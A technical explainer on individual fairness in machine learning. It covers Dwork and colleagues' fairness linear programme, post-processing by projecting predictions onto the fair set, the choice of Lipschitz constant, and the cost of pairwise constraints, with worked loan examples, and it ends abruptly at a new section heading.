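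A softer approach would penalise the vendor for unfairness without forbidding it. Suppose the bank incurred a penalty of 0.1 for each unit by which the gap between two applicants exceeded their distance. In the first version of the example, it would approve A and reject B and C. The gap would be too large by 0.90 between A and B and by 0.75 between A and C, for a total penalty of 0.165, far less than the gain of 1. A high enough penalty would change that decision, but whoever sets it has to know how much the vendor stands to gain. A hard constraint works without this knowledge, which suits a framework that assumes nobody can inspect the vendor's motives. Even so, most methods for training individually fair models put a relaxed form of the condition into the training objective, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

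The loss can reflect prejudice as well as commercial judgment. Suppose the bank dislikes B so much that it counts approving B as a loss of 100, with A and C at their original values. The programme then gives B and C no chance of approval, and A can have at most a 10% chance because A is at distance 0.10 from B. The bank's gain falls from 0.445 to 0.10, because it can't turn B away without also turning away most people similar to B.

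For the same reason, Dwork and colleagues say the constraint prevents reverse tokenism. A bank that rejected one excellent majority applicant as a token would also have to give everyone close to that applicant a very low chance of acceptance. But this protection depends on the metric. If the bank wanted none of B's near neighbours as customers, it could exclude B without losing anyone else it wanted.

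A vendor with different interests can get a very different result from the same metric. Suppose a company sells debt counselling and values the three applicants in the opposite order, at −0.5 for A, −0.2 for B and 1 for C. The fair classifier that is best for the company shows an advertisement to A with probability 0.75, to B with probability 0.80 and to C with probability 1.

### Why everyone's chances can jump

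In the loan example, A's chance of approval fell from 100% to 25% when the bank changed its opinion only of C, although nothing about A had changed. The table shows where the switch happens.

| Bank's value for approving C | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Bank's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 100% | 90% | 75% | 0.445 |
| −0.79 | 100% | 90% | 75% | 0.2275 |
| −0.81 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 0.22 |
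| −0.90 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 0.22 |

Each possible set of chances for A, B and C is a point in three-dimensional space. The fair ones form a solid with flat faces, each of which comes from one of the constraints. The bank's gain changes at a constant rate along any straight line through this solid. If moving one way raises the gain, the bank should keep going until it meets a face, then follow that face to an edge and the edge to a corner. Some corner is therefore always optimal.

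The two solutions in the example are opposite ends of one edge. Moving along this edge changes everyone's chance by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. Raising everyone's chance by 0.01 changes the bank's gain by 0.01 times the sum of the three values. When C's value is −0.5, that sum is 0.3, so the bank gains most at the top of the edge. When C's value is −0.9, the sum is −0.1, so the bank gains most at the bottom. At −0.8 the sum is zero, so every point on the edge gives the bank a gain of 0.22, and A's chance could be anything from 25% to 100%, depending on which solution the software returns.

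This happens in larger populations too. When a decision has two outcomes, raising or lowering everyone's chance of approval by the same amount never violates the total variation constraints. So if the vendor's values for approval add up to more than zero, the best fair classifier raises everyone's chance until at least one person is certain to be approved. If they add up to less than zero, it lowers everyone's chance until at least one person has none. When the metric places everyone close together, all the chances end up near one or all end up near zero, and a small revision to the vendor's estimates can switch them from one to the other.

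The vendor loses very little from the jump. *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the best achievable value is the best over a finite number of corners, so it changes gradually even when the best corner changes. In the table, the bank's gain falls by only 0.0075 between the second row and the third, while every applicant's chance falls by 75 percentage points. A bank that looked only at its profits might not notice the drop in applicants' chances.

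Large changes in the loss can also have no effect. C's value can be anywhere between −0.8 and 0 without changing anyone's chances, and changes to several values can cancel out. *Sensitivity analysis*, a set of university teaching notes, gives an example of a linear programme in which one change would have moved the optimum by itself, but other changes made at the same time kept it in place. In the loan example, if C's value fell to −0.9 and A's rose to 1.2, the chances would stay at 1, 0.90 and 0.75.

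None of this violates individual fairness, which compares people under one classifier and does not limit how much a person's chances may change when the vendor replaces that classifier. But an applicant in A's position might reasonably object to losing a loan because the bank revised its opinion of somebody else.

A standard way to reduce such jumps is to add a strongly convex term to the objective, meaning one that curves upwards in every direction, so that the best point moves gradually. *Pointwise Lipschitz Continuous Graph Algorithms* (2024) does this for a wider class of optimisation problems, because small changes in the weights can lead to drastically different optimal solutions. For example, the bank could subtract from its gain 0.1 times the sum of the squared differences between each applicant's chance and 50%. When C's value fell from −0.79 to −0.81, A's chance would then drop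 only from about 63% to 60%, and the bank would give up less than 2% of its best possible gain. The 2012 programme has no such term. Methods that move an existing model's predictions to the nearest fair ones minimise a squared distance, which makes them steadier in the same way.

### What "solved efficiently" means

Dwork and colleagues say that the programme can be "solved efficiently". They prove that, for both outcome distances, its size is polynomial in the number of people and the number of outcomes, meaning that the unknowns and constraints grow no faster than some fixed power of those two numbers. If the size grows with the square of the number of people, for example, doubling the number of people multiplies the size by four.

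The size matters because Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that computers can solve any linear programme in time polynomial in its size. The popular simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, is usually fast, but mathematicians have constructed programmes on which it takes exponentially many steps. Checking every combination of yes/no decisions for a group of applicants would be far slower, since the number of combinations doubles with each new applicant.

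To a computer scientist, "efficient" therefore describes how computing time grows with the size of the problem. An efficient calculation can still be too large for a bank with a million customers, since the constraints cover every pair of customers.

The guarantee also depends on which people the programme lists. Dwork and colleagues assume that it lists real individuals, not every possible combination of characteristics. De Raaij points out that the second list can be much larger. If a bank records m yes/no features, there are 2^m possible applicants, so 30 features give more than a billion. A programme that listed them all would still be polynomial in the number of people, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features.

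This helps reconcile the 2012 result with the statement in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that enforcing such pairwise constraints directly is generally intractable. The survey is about training models, which have to treat similar people alike for any input they might receive. The 2012 programme returns a table of probabilities for the people on its list, with no rule for the next applicant. Dwork and colleagues recognise that extending the table from a sample to everyone is a further challenge, and Rothblum and Yona (2018) point out in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that fairness on a training set does not carry over to the wider population.

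Researchers still use this approach where they can keep the number of unknowns small. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) applies it to people who may change their features to get a better decision. Its classifier draws a cutoff at random, and the task is to choose each cutoff's probability. The loss is the error rate, and a constant sets how strict the fairness requirement is. The problem is difficult in general because the unknown is an entire function, but the paper rewrites it as a linear programme that standard methods such as simplex can solve.

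### Checking a finished classifier

Dwork and colleagues envisage an outside examiner, who can use the same inequalities to test whether a finished classifier is fair. Testing is easier than optimising because each person's chances of getting each outcome are already known. The examiner only has to put them into the inequalities, and doesn't need to know the vendor's loss function.

Suppose a lender gives A, B and C chances of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75. The classifier is unfair because A and B differ by 0.15 at a distance of 0.10, although the other two pairs are within their limits. The examiner can also divide each pair's gap by its distance. The largest result, here 1.5, is the smallest Lipschitz constant L that the classifier satisfies. A regulator could use this number to compare two lenders that both fail.

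An examiner who sees only decisions would have to run the classifier many times on the same files, because a bank that approves A and rejects B might have given them chances of 100% and 90%, which is fair. A thousand runs would usually estimate B's 80% chance to within about two and a half percentage points, which is accurate enough to show that this lender is unfair. For decisions that a bank can't repeat, the examiner would need access to the probabilities.

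Certifying a classifier for everyone it might assess is a different problem from checking a list of people. The 2026 survey distinguishes auditing, which searches for a pair of similar people with different outcomes, from verification, which aims to prove that no such pair exists. A common way to verify a neural network is to make two copies of it, feed them two inputs that must be similar, and use a solver to check whether the outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance.

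*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts training from networks that a verification program has already proved fair over the entire input space. These initial networks are quick to verify but less accurate, and the argument that the trained classifiers are fair depends partly on them.

Proofs of this kind require a great deal of computation for large models. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) report that verification methods usually fail on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons. They propose monitoring a model while it is in use instead. Their tool, Clemont, stores past decisions and compares each new one with them. If earlier inputs within a chosen distance of the new input led to clearly different outputs, it raises an alarm and lists them for a human expert to examine. Clemont needs no access to the model's inner workings,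 and it took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision on models with more than 350 million parameters.

An alarm proves that the model violates the monitored standard, but a model that raises no alarms may still be unfair, because the people who would reveal a violation may not have applied yet. Gupta and colleagues see this as partly an advantage. Almost any yes/no classifier would fail a test on all possible inputs because of its cutoff, whereas monitoring counts only the cases that arise. They also found that models trained with leading methods for making outputs robust produced fewer violations in use, but still a considerable number.

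## Projecting a model's predictions onto the fair set

A bank whose classifier fails a fairness check could start again by stating its losses and solving the fairness linear programme, or it could keep its model and correct the predictions. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) adapts the 2012 programme for the second approach.

Methods for individual fairness can change the training data, the training itself or the outputs of a finished model. Petersen and colleagues note that the few earlier methods all worked during training. That is expensive for large models such as the language model BERT, which most organisations download and adjust because they can't afford to train their own. Correcting the outputs, called *post-processing*, avoids retraining. According to *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*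 (2026), it is particularly valuable for pre-trained models and for black-box models, whose workings the user can't see.

Suppose a model has made a prediction ŷ_i for each person x_i in a group of n people. The task is to find new predictions f_i that are fair and as close as possible to the old ones. Petersen and colleagues write this as their problem (2.3):

minimise ½ Σ D(f_i, ŷ_i)², summed over all people i

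subject to D(f_i, f_j) ≤ L·d(x_i, x_j) for every pair i, j

If each prediction is a single number, such as a chance of repaying a loan, D is the absolute difference between two predictions. The problem is then to make the sum of the squared changes as small as possible (the ½ is a convention and doesn't affect the answer). The fair set contains every set of predictions that satisfies the constraints, and global projection replaces a model's predictions with the closest member of the fair set.

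The calculation needs only the predictions, the distance between each pair of people, and a value for L. It doesn't use the model's weights, its training data or the true outcomes, so a regulator or a customer of the model's developer could do it if they had a similarity metric.

Petersen and colleagues used global projection as a starting point and a baseline. They preferred a looser method of their own, which was faster and kept more accuracy in their experiment.

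### How the two optimisation problems differ

| | Fairness linear programme (2012) | Global projection (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The vendor's loss for each person and outcome, and the distances | A trained model's predictions, the distances and L |
| Objective | Lowest expected loss | Smallest sum of squared changes |
| Interests it encodes | Whatever the vendor wants | Staying close to the model |
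| Limit on each pair | d(x,y) | L·d(x,y) |
| Type of problem | Linear | Quadratic, for single-number predictions |
| Best solution | Sometimes many | Always exactly one |

The third row matters most in practice. In the earlier example, a bank and a debt-counselling company used the same metric but got very different classifiers because they wanted different customers. If both had started from the same predictions of who would repay, global projection would have given them the same corrected predictions. Under global projection, the vendor's interests affect the result only as far as the original model already reflects them.

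Expanding the square shows how the objectives are related:

½(f − ŷ)² = ½f² − ŷf + ½ŷ²

The last term is fixed. The middle term is an objective of the kind used in the 2012 paper, in which the vendor gains ŷ by approving a person. Alone, it would lead the vendor to approve everyone, since no predicted chance is negative. The term ½f² adds a penalty that grows faster as a person's chance of approval rises, so the best solution can include chances between 0 and 1.

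Dwork and colleagues also use "post-processing", but they mean the vendor's further processing of a fair classifier's outcomes. Global projection instead repairs a classifier that isn't fair.

### The shape of the fair set

A model's predictions for two people, A and B, can be plotted as a point on a graph, with A's prediction on one axis and B's on the other. If the predictions may differ by at most 0.10, the fair points form a diagonal strip around the line where the two predictions are equal. With three people the graph has three dimensions, and each pair's limit restricts the fair points to a slab between two parallel planes. The fair set is where all the slabs overlap. In the linear programming example, the distances between the three loan applicants are 0.10 for A and B, 0.20 for B and C, and 0.25 for A and C, so the fair set is a tube with six flat sides that runs along the line where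 all three predictions are equal.

The fair set is convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two sets of predictions are fair, their average is also fair, because the gap between two people's averaged predictions can't exceed the average of the two original gaps.

Because the fair set is convex, only one fair point is closest to the model's predictions. If two were equally close, the point halfway between them would also be fair and would be closer. The fair set is never empty, because giving everyone the same prediction is always fair.

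The projection is also stable, because projecting two points onto a closed convex set never moves them further apart. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (2025) gives a short proof of this standard result. At the closest fair point, the direction back to the original predictions makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction to any other fair point. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards that other point would reach a fair point closer to the original. Because this holds at both projected points, the two originals must be at least as far apart as their projections.

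If a bank changes one applicant's prediction by 0.02, nobody's corrected prediction can change by more than 0.02. In the linear programme, by contrast, a change of 0.02 in the bank's value for approving C lowered every applicant's chance of approval by 75 percentage points.

When each prediction is a single number, projection also leaves the average prediction unchanged. Adding the same amount to everyone's prediction doesn't affect fairness, so any shift in the average could be removed, which would reduce the total squared change. The corrected predictions also stay within the range of the original ones, so predicted probabilities remain between 0 and 1 without extra constraints.

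### Projecting the three applicants

Suppose L is 1 and a model predicts that A, B and C have chances of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40 of repaying a loan. Two of the three gaps between these predictions are larger than the fairness condition allows.

| Pair | Largest gap allowed | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

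In the solution, the limits for A and B and for A and C are both binding, meaning that the gaps are exactly as large as they may be. If A's new prediction is f, B's is therefore f − 0.10 and C's is f − 0.25. The sum of the squared changes is

(f − 0.90)² + (f − 0.60)² + (f − 0.65)²

This is smallest when f is the average of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.65, which is about 0.717. The corrected predictions are about 0.717 for A, 0.617 for B and 0.467 for C.

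A binding limit lowers the higher prediction and raises the lower one by the same amount. A falls by 0.183, of which 0.117 matches B's rise and 0.067 matches C's, allowing for rounding. Both limits move the predictions closer together, as they should, which confirms that both belong in the solution. The limit between B and C is not binding.

C's prediction rises only because of A. B and C were already within their limit, so without A, C would have stayed at 0.40. Without B, C would have risen further, to 0.525, and A would have fallen only to 0.775. With B present, A falls further, so C doesn't need to rise as much.

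The projected predictions lie somewhat above the midpoint of the edge of the fair set that joins the bank's two best classifiers in the linear programme.

If the bank uses the corrected predictions as probabilities of approval, its decisions satisfy the Lipschitz condition. A cutoff at 50% would still violate the condition, because it would separate B from C.

### Consistency without knowing who was right

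Petersen and colleagues illustrate the purpose of their work with a biased model that decides who sees an advertisement for a Python programming job. Alice, Charlie and Dave all have Python experience, but the model chooses Charlie and Dave and leaves Alice out. The obvious remedy is to show her the advertisement too.

Global projection gives a different answer. If the distance between any two of the three people is 0, their fair predictions must be equal. With the model's yes counted as 1 and its no as 0, the closest equal predictions are the average, 2/3 for each person. Alice's chance of a yes rises from 0 to 2/3, but Charlie and Dave each lose a third of theirs, because nothing in the calculation indicates that the error was leaving Alice out.

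The result depends on how many people the model treated each way. If it had wrongly rejected 99 of 100 identical candidates and accepted one, projection would make it consistent by giving all 100 a 1% chance of acceptance, including the one it had correctly accepted. Global projection therefore suits models that are mostly right and occasionally inconsistent. It can leave a bias against most of the people in one part of the population almost unchanged.

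### Choosing the Lipschitz constant

For the three applicants, the choice of L leads to these predictions:

| L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.608 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.617 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 4 or more | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

At L = 0, everyone gets the average. At L = 4, the original predictions are already fair, because the largest ratio of a gap in predictions to a distance is 0.40/0.10, for A and B. Between these values, a prediction can rise and then fall as the standard gets stricter. As L falls from 4, B's prediction rises to 0.625 at L = 1.5 and then declines towards 0.600.

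Any finite set of predictions satisfies the condition for some large enough L, provided that no two people at distance 0 have different predictions. A claim that a model is "individually fair" therefore means little without a value of L and a metric with a justified scale. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, call a model fair if its constant is at most 1. To get a more stable measurement, they ignore the 1% of pairs with the largest ratios. Among 1,000 people, this leaves out almost 5,000 pairs, though a single pair with a ratio above 1 violates the 2012 definition.

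A learned metric doesn't determine L, so somebody has to choose it. Petersen and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the accuracy and fairness for each. Their results show a decision-maker how much accuracy would be lost at each level of strictness, but not which level is fair.

The scale of the predictions also matters. Petersen and colleagues also work with logits, the raw scores that many models convert into probabilities. For a decision with two outcomes, the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). To get the gap between two people's logits, take the logarithm of the ratio between their chances of approval and the logarithm of the ratio between their chances of rejection, and add the absolute values. The gap is therefore at least as large as the log-ratio distance, so predictions that satisfy the Lipschitz condition in logits also satisfy it under that distance. If the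 gap can be at most 0.1, someone compared with a person at 50% can have a chance between 47.5% and 52.5%, and someone compared with a person at 1% can have a chance between about 0.9% and 1.1%.

### Accuracy and people who are far apart

Projection can't increase the total squared error if the true chances are in the fair set. It leaves points in the set where they are and never moves two points further apart, so the corrected predictions are at least as close to the true chances as the originals were. For example, if the true chances of A, B and C are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50, which satisfy all three limits, projection cuts the total squared error from 0.055 to about 0.003. If the model's original predictions were exactly right, the true chances would be outside the fair set, and projection would raise the error from 0 to about 0.052.

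Petersen and colleagues found that the corrected predictions were far from the original ones and performed poorly. They attribute this to the constraints on pairs of dissimilar people. The same value of L applies to every pair, so a value strict enough for similar people may be too strict for dissimilar ones.

For example, suppose a model predicts 0.55 and 0.45 for two nearly identical applicants, who are 0.05 apart. It also accurately predicts 0.95 for a very strong applicant and 0.05 for a very weak one, who are 0.60 apart. With L = 2, neither pair violates its limit. Lowering L to 1 halves the gap between the similar applicants, as intended, but it also limits the gap between the strong and weak applicants to 0.60. If no other constraint interferes, their predictions become 0.80 and 0.20. The bank now overestimates the weak applicant's chance of repaying by 15 percentage points, even though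 the weak and strong applicants are not similar.

A defender of the 2012 definition could blame the metric, since Dwork and colleagues want very dissimilar people to be at a distance close to 1 under total variation. A regulator who set the distance between the strong and weak applicants at 0.90 would solve the problem, unless the distances along a chain of applicants between them forced their predictions closer together. This reply works for a metric designed with the condition in mind, but less well for a learned metric, which may rank pairs sensibly without its distances being proportional to the differences in treatment that would be fair.

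Zhao and Ng argue that even a few difficult comparisons can force substantial changes to predictions and reduce accuracy unnecessarily. How much each person's prediction changes depends on how many people are on each side of a comparison. Suppose 100 identical applicants have a prediction of 0.50, and one applicant at distance 0.10 from them has 0.90. With L = 1, projection lowers the single applicant to about 0.603 and raises the others by only 0.003 each. This is a good result if the 0.90 was an unjustified favour, but if the applicant had an unusual strength that the metric left out, one person bears almost all of the effect of the metric's error.

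### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians call this optimisation problem Lipschitz-constrained regression. Regression estimates a function from noisy observations, for example how a crop's yield depends on rainfall. If the function can't change too quickly, a natural estimate is the one with the smallest total squared error among all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. Finding this estimate at the observed points means moving the measurements as little as possible to make every pair satisfy the constraint. Global projection solves the same problem with a model's predictions in place of the measurements.

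*Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2011) used a version of the problem for single numbers a decade before Petersen and colleagues. *Regression via Kirszbraun Extension* (Biess, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) extended it to predictions made up of several numbers, under the name "Lipschitz smoothing", and used it to teach a simulated robot arm with three links to imitate the poses of an arm with five. In this extended version, the constraints are quadratic as well as the objective. A computer can still solve it in polynomial time because it is convex, although problems with quadratic constraints can be intractable in general. *Smooth Sailing* (2025) solves the single-number version to estimate the noise in measurements from different places, using CVXPY, the same optimisation software as Petersen and colleagues.

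In regression, the constraint reflects an assumption that the true function is smooth and that sharp differences between neighbouring measurements are noise. Individual fairness requires similar treatment even if the true differences are sharp, so the two fields choose L for different reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues choose it to minimise a bound on the error of future predictions, and their procedure generally selects a larger L as the sample grows, since more data can support a more detailed function. This would make little sense as a fairness rule, because a bank would be allowed to treat similar people less alike after gaining customers.

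Statistical guarantees also depend on assumptions that may fail for a biased model. *Smooth Sailing* and similar work treat the errors as measurement noise. For functions of one variable, *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator* (2022) reports that the expected squared error of the least-squares estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of observations. This is the best rate that any method can guarantee. With eight times as many observations, the error falls to about a quarter. It shrinks because independent errors tend to cancel out among neighbours. An error that a model makes about everyone in one neighbourhood doesn't cancel out, and neither does a bias shared by all the judges of a metric.

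Gottlieb and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute changes instead of their squares, which turns the problem back into a linear programme. For the three applicants with L = 1, the smallest possible sum is 0.30. The predictions 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, which change only A's, achieve it, as do 0.65, 0.55 and 0.40 and every point on the line between these two solutions. C's prediction no longer has to change, and most or all of the change is to A's. But the best solution is no longer unique, so A's chance again depends partly on which one the software returns.

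## Why comparing every pair becomes expensive, and when the number can be cut

Both the fairness linear programme and global projection need a limit on every pair of people. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the pairs. The first three rows of the table use the dataset sizes from Petersen and colleagues' experiments, and the last row is for a bank with a million customers. The inequalities in the table are those of the fairness linear programme under total variation.

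| People | Pairs | Inequalities, 2 outcomes | Inequalities, 66 outcomes | Memory for the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | 286,146 | 572,292 | 38 million | 2.3 megabytes |
| 78,686 | 3.1 billion | 6.2 billion | 412 billion | 25 gigabytes |
| 235,842 | 27.8 billion | 55.6 billion | 3.7 trillion | 222 gigabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 1 trillion | 66.5 trillion | 4 terabytes |

With two outcomes, each pair needs one inequality in each direction. With 66 market segments, each pair needs 133 inequalities (two per segment and one for the sum over segments) and 66 extra unknowns. The log-ratio distance needs 132 inequalities per pair and no extra unknowns.

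Global projection can avoid some of this growth. Each of the 78,686 predictions in the table is a list of 28 scores, one for each occupation a person might have. If the outcome distance is the straight-line distance between two lists, each pair needs only one limit, but that limit is quadratic and involves 56 unknowns.

### Four separate costs

The number of pairs affects how hard it is to obtain the distances, store them, compute the best predictions, and repeat some of this work when new people join. A method that makes one of these tasks easier may not help with the others.

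The distances are quick to obtain if they come from a formula such as the Mahalanobis distance. A computer that evaluates ten million distances a second needs about five minutes to cover every pair among 78,686 people, and about 14 hours for a million people. An expert panel that took one minute per pair would need almost 4,800 hours for 757 people.

A formula also reduces the memory needed, because the computer can store people's features and calculate each distance when the solver needs it. With 20 features per person, the data for a million people takes up 160 megabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for storing the distance between every pair. This is slower, because a solver usually needs the same distances repeatedly and the computer has to recalculate them each time.

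The solver is usually the bottleneck. Gottlieb and colleagues put the running time of the naive method, which gives the whole problem to a standard solver, at order n³, and call this prohibitive for large datasets. They state the figure without deriving it. Biess and colleagues quote a general bound for interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the set of permitted solutions instead of from corner to corner. For n unknowns and m constraints, the bound is of order

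√m (m + n) n²

With one unknown per person and a constraint for every pair, m is about n²/2, and the bound grows like n⁵.

The two figures differ so much because the general bound allows every constraint to involve every unknown, whereas a fairness limit on single-number predictions involves only two. A solver that exploits this needs about n³ steps for each move towards the solution. The number of moves grows like √m in the worst case, roughly n here, but in practice interior-point solvers tend to need a few dozen whatever the size of the problem. The cubic figure is therefore the better guide to real running times.

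Even with cubic growth, going from 757 people to 78,686, about 104 times as many, would multiply the running time by 1.1 million. The 422 seconds that Petersen and colleagues measured for 757 points would become about 15 years. If the time grew with the fifth power, it would become about 160,000 years. Both n³ and n⁵ are polynomial, so they count as "efficient" in the 2012 paper's sense, but Dwork and colleagues wanted faster methods for very large instances.

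Adding one applicant to a group of n creates only n new pairs, but the best predictions depend on everyone in the group. If A in the projection example had applied a day after B and C, the bank would have had to recalculate and revise two predictions it might already have acted on. It could instead leave B at 0.50 and C at 0.40 and give A 0.60, the highest prediction their limits allow. This would be fair, but A's prediction would be lower than the 0.717 from projecting all three together.

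### Pairs that need no limit of their own

As with Ann, Bea and Cal, some limits follow from others. Suppose y lies between x and z, in the sense that d(x,y) + d(y,z) ≤ d(x,z). Both outcome distances in the 2012 paper obey the triangle inequality, so if the pairs x, y and y, z satisfy their limits,

D(M(x), M(z)) ≤ D(M(x), M(y)) + D(M(y), M(z)) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z) ≤ d(x,z)

The pair x, z then satisfies its limit automatically, and the solver can leave it out without changing the answer.

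The bank can remove the most limits when a single number determines the distances. If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their credit scores, the bank can sort everyone by score and limit the difference in chances only between neighbours in the list. A million applicants then need 999,999 limits instead of about 500 billion. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, applicants with the same score are at distance 0 and must have the same chances, so the bank can treat them as one unknown and add up their losses. The problem then has 101 unknowns and 100 limits, however many people apply.

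With two features, the saving depends on how the metric combines them. Suppose applicants fall into 100 types, with ten levels of income and ten of savings. If the distance between two types is proportional to the number of levels by which their incomes differ plus the number by which their savings differ, the shortest route that changes one feature by one level at a time is exactly as long as the direct distance. Only the 180 pairs of types that differ by one level in one feature need limits, out of 4,950 pairs. If the metric uses straight-line distance, a route through a third person is as short as the direct distance only when that person lies on the line between the other two. With finely measured features, this will almost never happen, and every pair may need its own limit.

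Total variation never exceeds 1, so the solver can also skip any pair for which L·d(x,y) is at least 1 without changing the result. If a million people fell into 100 equal clusters, and any two people in different clusters were at least that far apart, the solver could skip all pairs between clusters, leaving about 5 billion.

Finding redundant pairs can take a lot of computation when the metric has no obvious structure. With n people, testing one pair against every possible intermediate person takes about n steps, so testing all pairs takes about n³ steps, which is no better than the naive method for solving the problem.

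A limit can also be necessary in general but irrelevant to a particular solution. With two outcomes, the fairness linear programme has one unknown per person, and that many well-chosen limits are enough to determine its best value. For 757 people, at most 757 of the 572,292 limits are needed, though nobody knows beforehand which ones. A standard technique, constraint generation, finds them by trial. It solves the problem with a few limits, checks every pair, adds the limits that the solution violates, and solves again until the solution violates none. That solution is also the best one for the full problem, because leaving out limits could only have made the objective better.

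The three loan applicants show how this works for global projection. The distance from A to C is 0.25 directly and 0.30 through B, so no limit is redundant. If the solver starts without the limit on A and C, it returns about 0.733, 0.633 and 0.433. A and C now differ by 0.30, which exceeds their limit by 0.05. The solver then adds that limit and returns the correct answer, 0.717, 0.617 and 0.467. The limit on B and C affected the first attempt but not the final solution.

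Checking every pair still takes order n² steps per round, but each check is only one subtraction and one comparison. How much computation the technique saves depends on how many rounds it takes and how many limits it adds, which vary by problem.

### Spanners

If a small error in the distances is acceptable, far more pairs become redundant. People can be represented as points in a network, and each limit the solver keeps as a link whose length is the distance between two people. The network is a spanner with stretch 1 + δ if, for every pair, some route along the links is at most 1 + δ times as long as the direct distance. With δ = 0.05, every pair has a route at most 5% longer than the direct distance.

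Gottlieb and colleagues prove that limits on the links of a spanner are almost enough. Take any two people x and z, and let x = v₀, v₁, …, v_j = z be a short route between them. If f is a set of predictions that satisfies the limit on every link,

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ Σ |f(v_i) − f(v_{i+1})| ≤ L Σ d(v_i, v_{i+1}) ≤ (1 + δ) L d(x,z)

So every pair in the population satisfies its limit up to a factor of 1 + δ, including the pairs the solver never checked. The same argument works for total variation and the log-ratio distance.

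A regulator who treats fairness as a hard constraint may not accept even a 5% excess. Dividing the distance on every link by 1 + δ before solving cancels the stretch, so every pair stays within its original limit. For the three applicants, dropping the link between A and C gives a stretch of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. Dividing the other two distances, 0.10 and 0.20, by 1.2 leaves 0.083 and 0.167, which add up to 0.25. Projection then gives 0.711, 0.628 and 0.461. All three pairs are within their limits, and no prediction differs from the correct answer by more than about 0.011.

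The stricter limits reduce the vendor's gain, but under total variation the loss is easy to bound. The vendor can mix the best fair classifier with the best lottery that gives everyone the same chances, using the lottery with probability δ/(1 + δ). Mixing divides every gap by exactly 1 + δ, so the mixture satisfies the stricter limits. With δ = 0.05, the vendor therefore loses at most 4.8% of the best fair classifier's advantage over the lottery. In the linear programming example, the bank's best gain was 0.445 and the best lottery, approving everyone, gained 0.3, so the bank would lose at most 0.007.

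The number of links a spanner needs depends on the doubling dimension of the metric. A ball of radius R is everyone within distance R of some person. The doubling dimension is the smallest k for which any ball can be covered by 2^k balls of half its radius. On a line, two half-length intervals cover an interval, so k is 1. In a plane, it takes seven discs of half the radius to cover a disc, so k is about 2.8. At the other extreme, if every two people in a population of a million are 0.5 apart, a ball of radius 0.5 contains everyone and a ball of half that radius contains one person, so a million of the smaller balls are needed and k is about 20.

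Gottlieb and colleagues construct spanners in which each person has at most δ^(−O(k)) links, where O(k) is at most a constant times k. For fixed δ and k, the number of limits therefore grows in proportion to n instead of n². The construction takes a little more than linear time and doesn't evaluate every distance, so it also avoids most of the work of obtaining and storing the distances.

In the two-feature example with straight-line distances, linking only adjacent types gives a stretch of 1.41, because going around a corner is longer than cutting across it. Adding links between diagonal neighbours brings the total to 342, or 7% of the 4,950 pairs, and reduces the stretch to about 1.08. Limits on these linked pairs then constrain all the other pairs as well.

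The exponential dependence on k is the weak point. If each person needed exactly (1/δ)^k links, a precision of δ = 0.1 would mean 100 links per person at k = 2 and a million at k = 6, which would not reduce the number of comparisons for a bank with a million customers. When every two people are 0.5 apart, a route through a third person is twice as long as the direct distance, so any spanner with a stretch below 2 must keep every pair.

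Even then, the solver can sometimes use fewer limits if it adds imaginary people. Suppose there are two outcomes and every two applicants are 0.5 apart. The bank can add an imaginary applicant at distance 0.25 from all the others and limit only the pairs that include this applicant. The chances of any two real applicants can then differ by at most 0.5, as required. This rules out nothing that was fair before, because the imaginary applicant's chance can always be set halfway between the highest and lowest real ones. The change replaces 500 billion limits with a million, but it works because all the real applicants are the same distance apart.

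With the spanner in place, Gottlieb and colleagues approximately solve the regression version of global projection in time

η^(−O(k)) n ln³ n

where η is the error they allow. Their method requires one number per person and uses a fast solver that satisfies each limit only approximately. Small excesses add up along a route, so they build spanners in which every short route has at most a constant times ln n links. The predictions that come out are not exactly fair, but each is within a small multiple of η of a set that is. An organisation that needs exact fairness has to make a further correction.

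Biess and colleagues use the same idea when each person has several numbers. For a fixed accuracy, their running time grows roughly like m^(3/2), where m is the number of limits. It therefore grows like n³ again when every pair is included, but like n^1.5 on a spanner with a fixed number of links per person. Their algorithm gives each limit a weight and solves an easier problem that penalises large gaps without forbidding them. It then raises the weights where gaps are still too large and solves the problem again. The number of rounds grows like √m, and the algorithm averages the results from all of them.

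Whether real similarity metrics have a low doubling dimension is an empirical question. Dwork and colleagues say that many metrics in machine learning do, and Gottlieb and colleagues point out that data with many features may lie close to a surface with few dimensions. Neither paper measures the doubling dimension of a metric designed for fairness. Spanners could well work poorly on the rich personal data that Räz considers, in which every person is a separate case.

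### Two outcomes and minimum-cost flow

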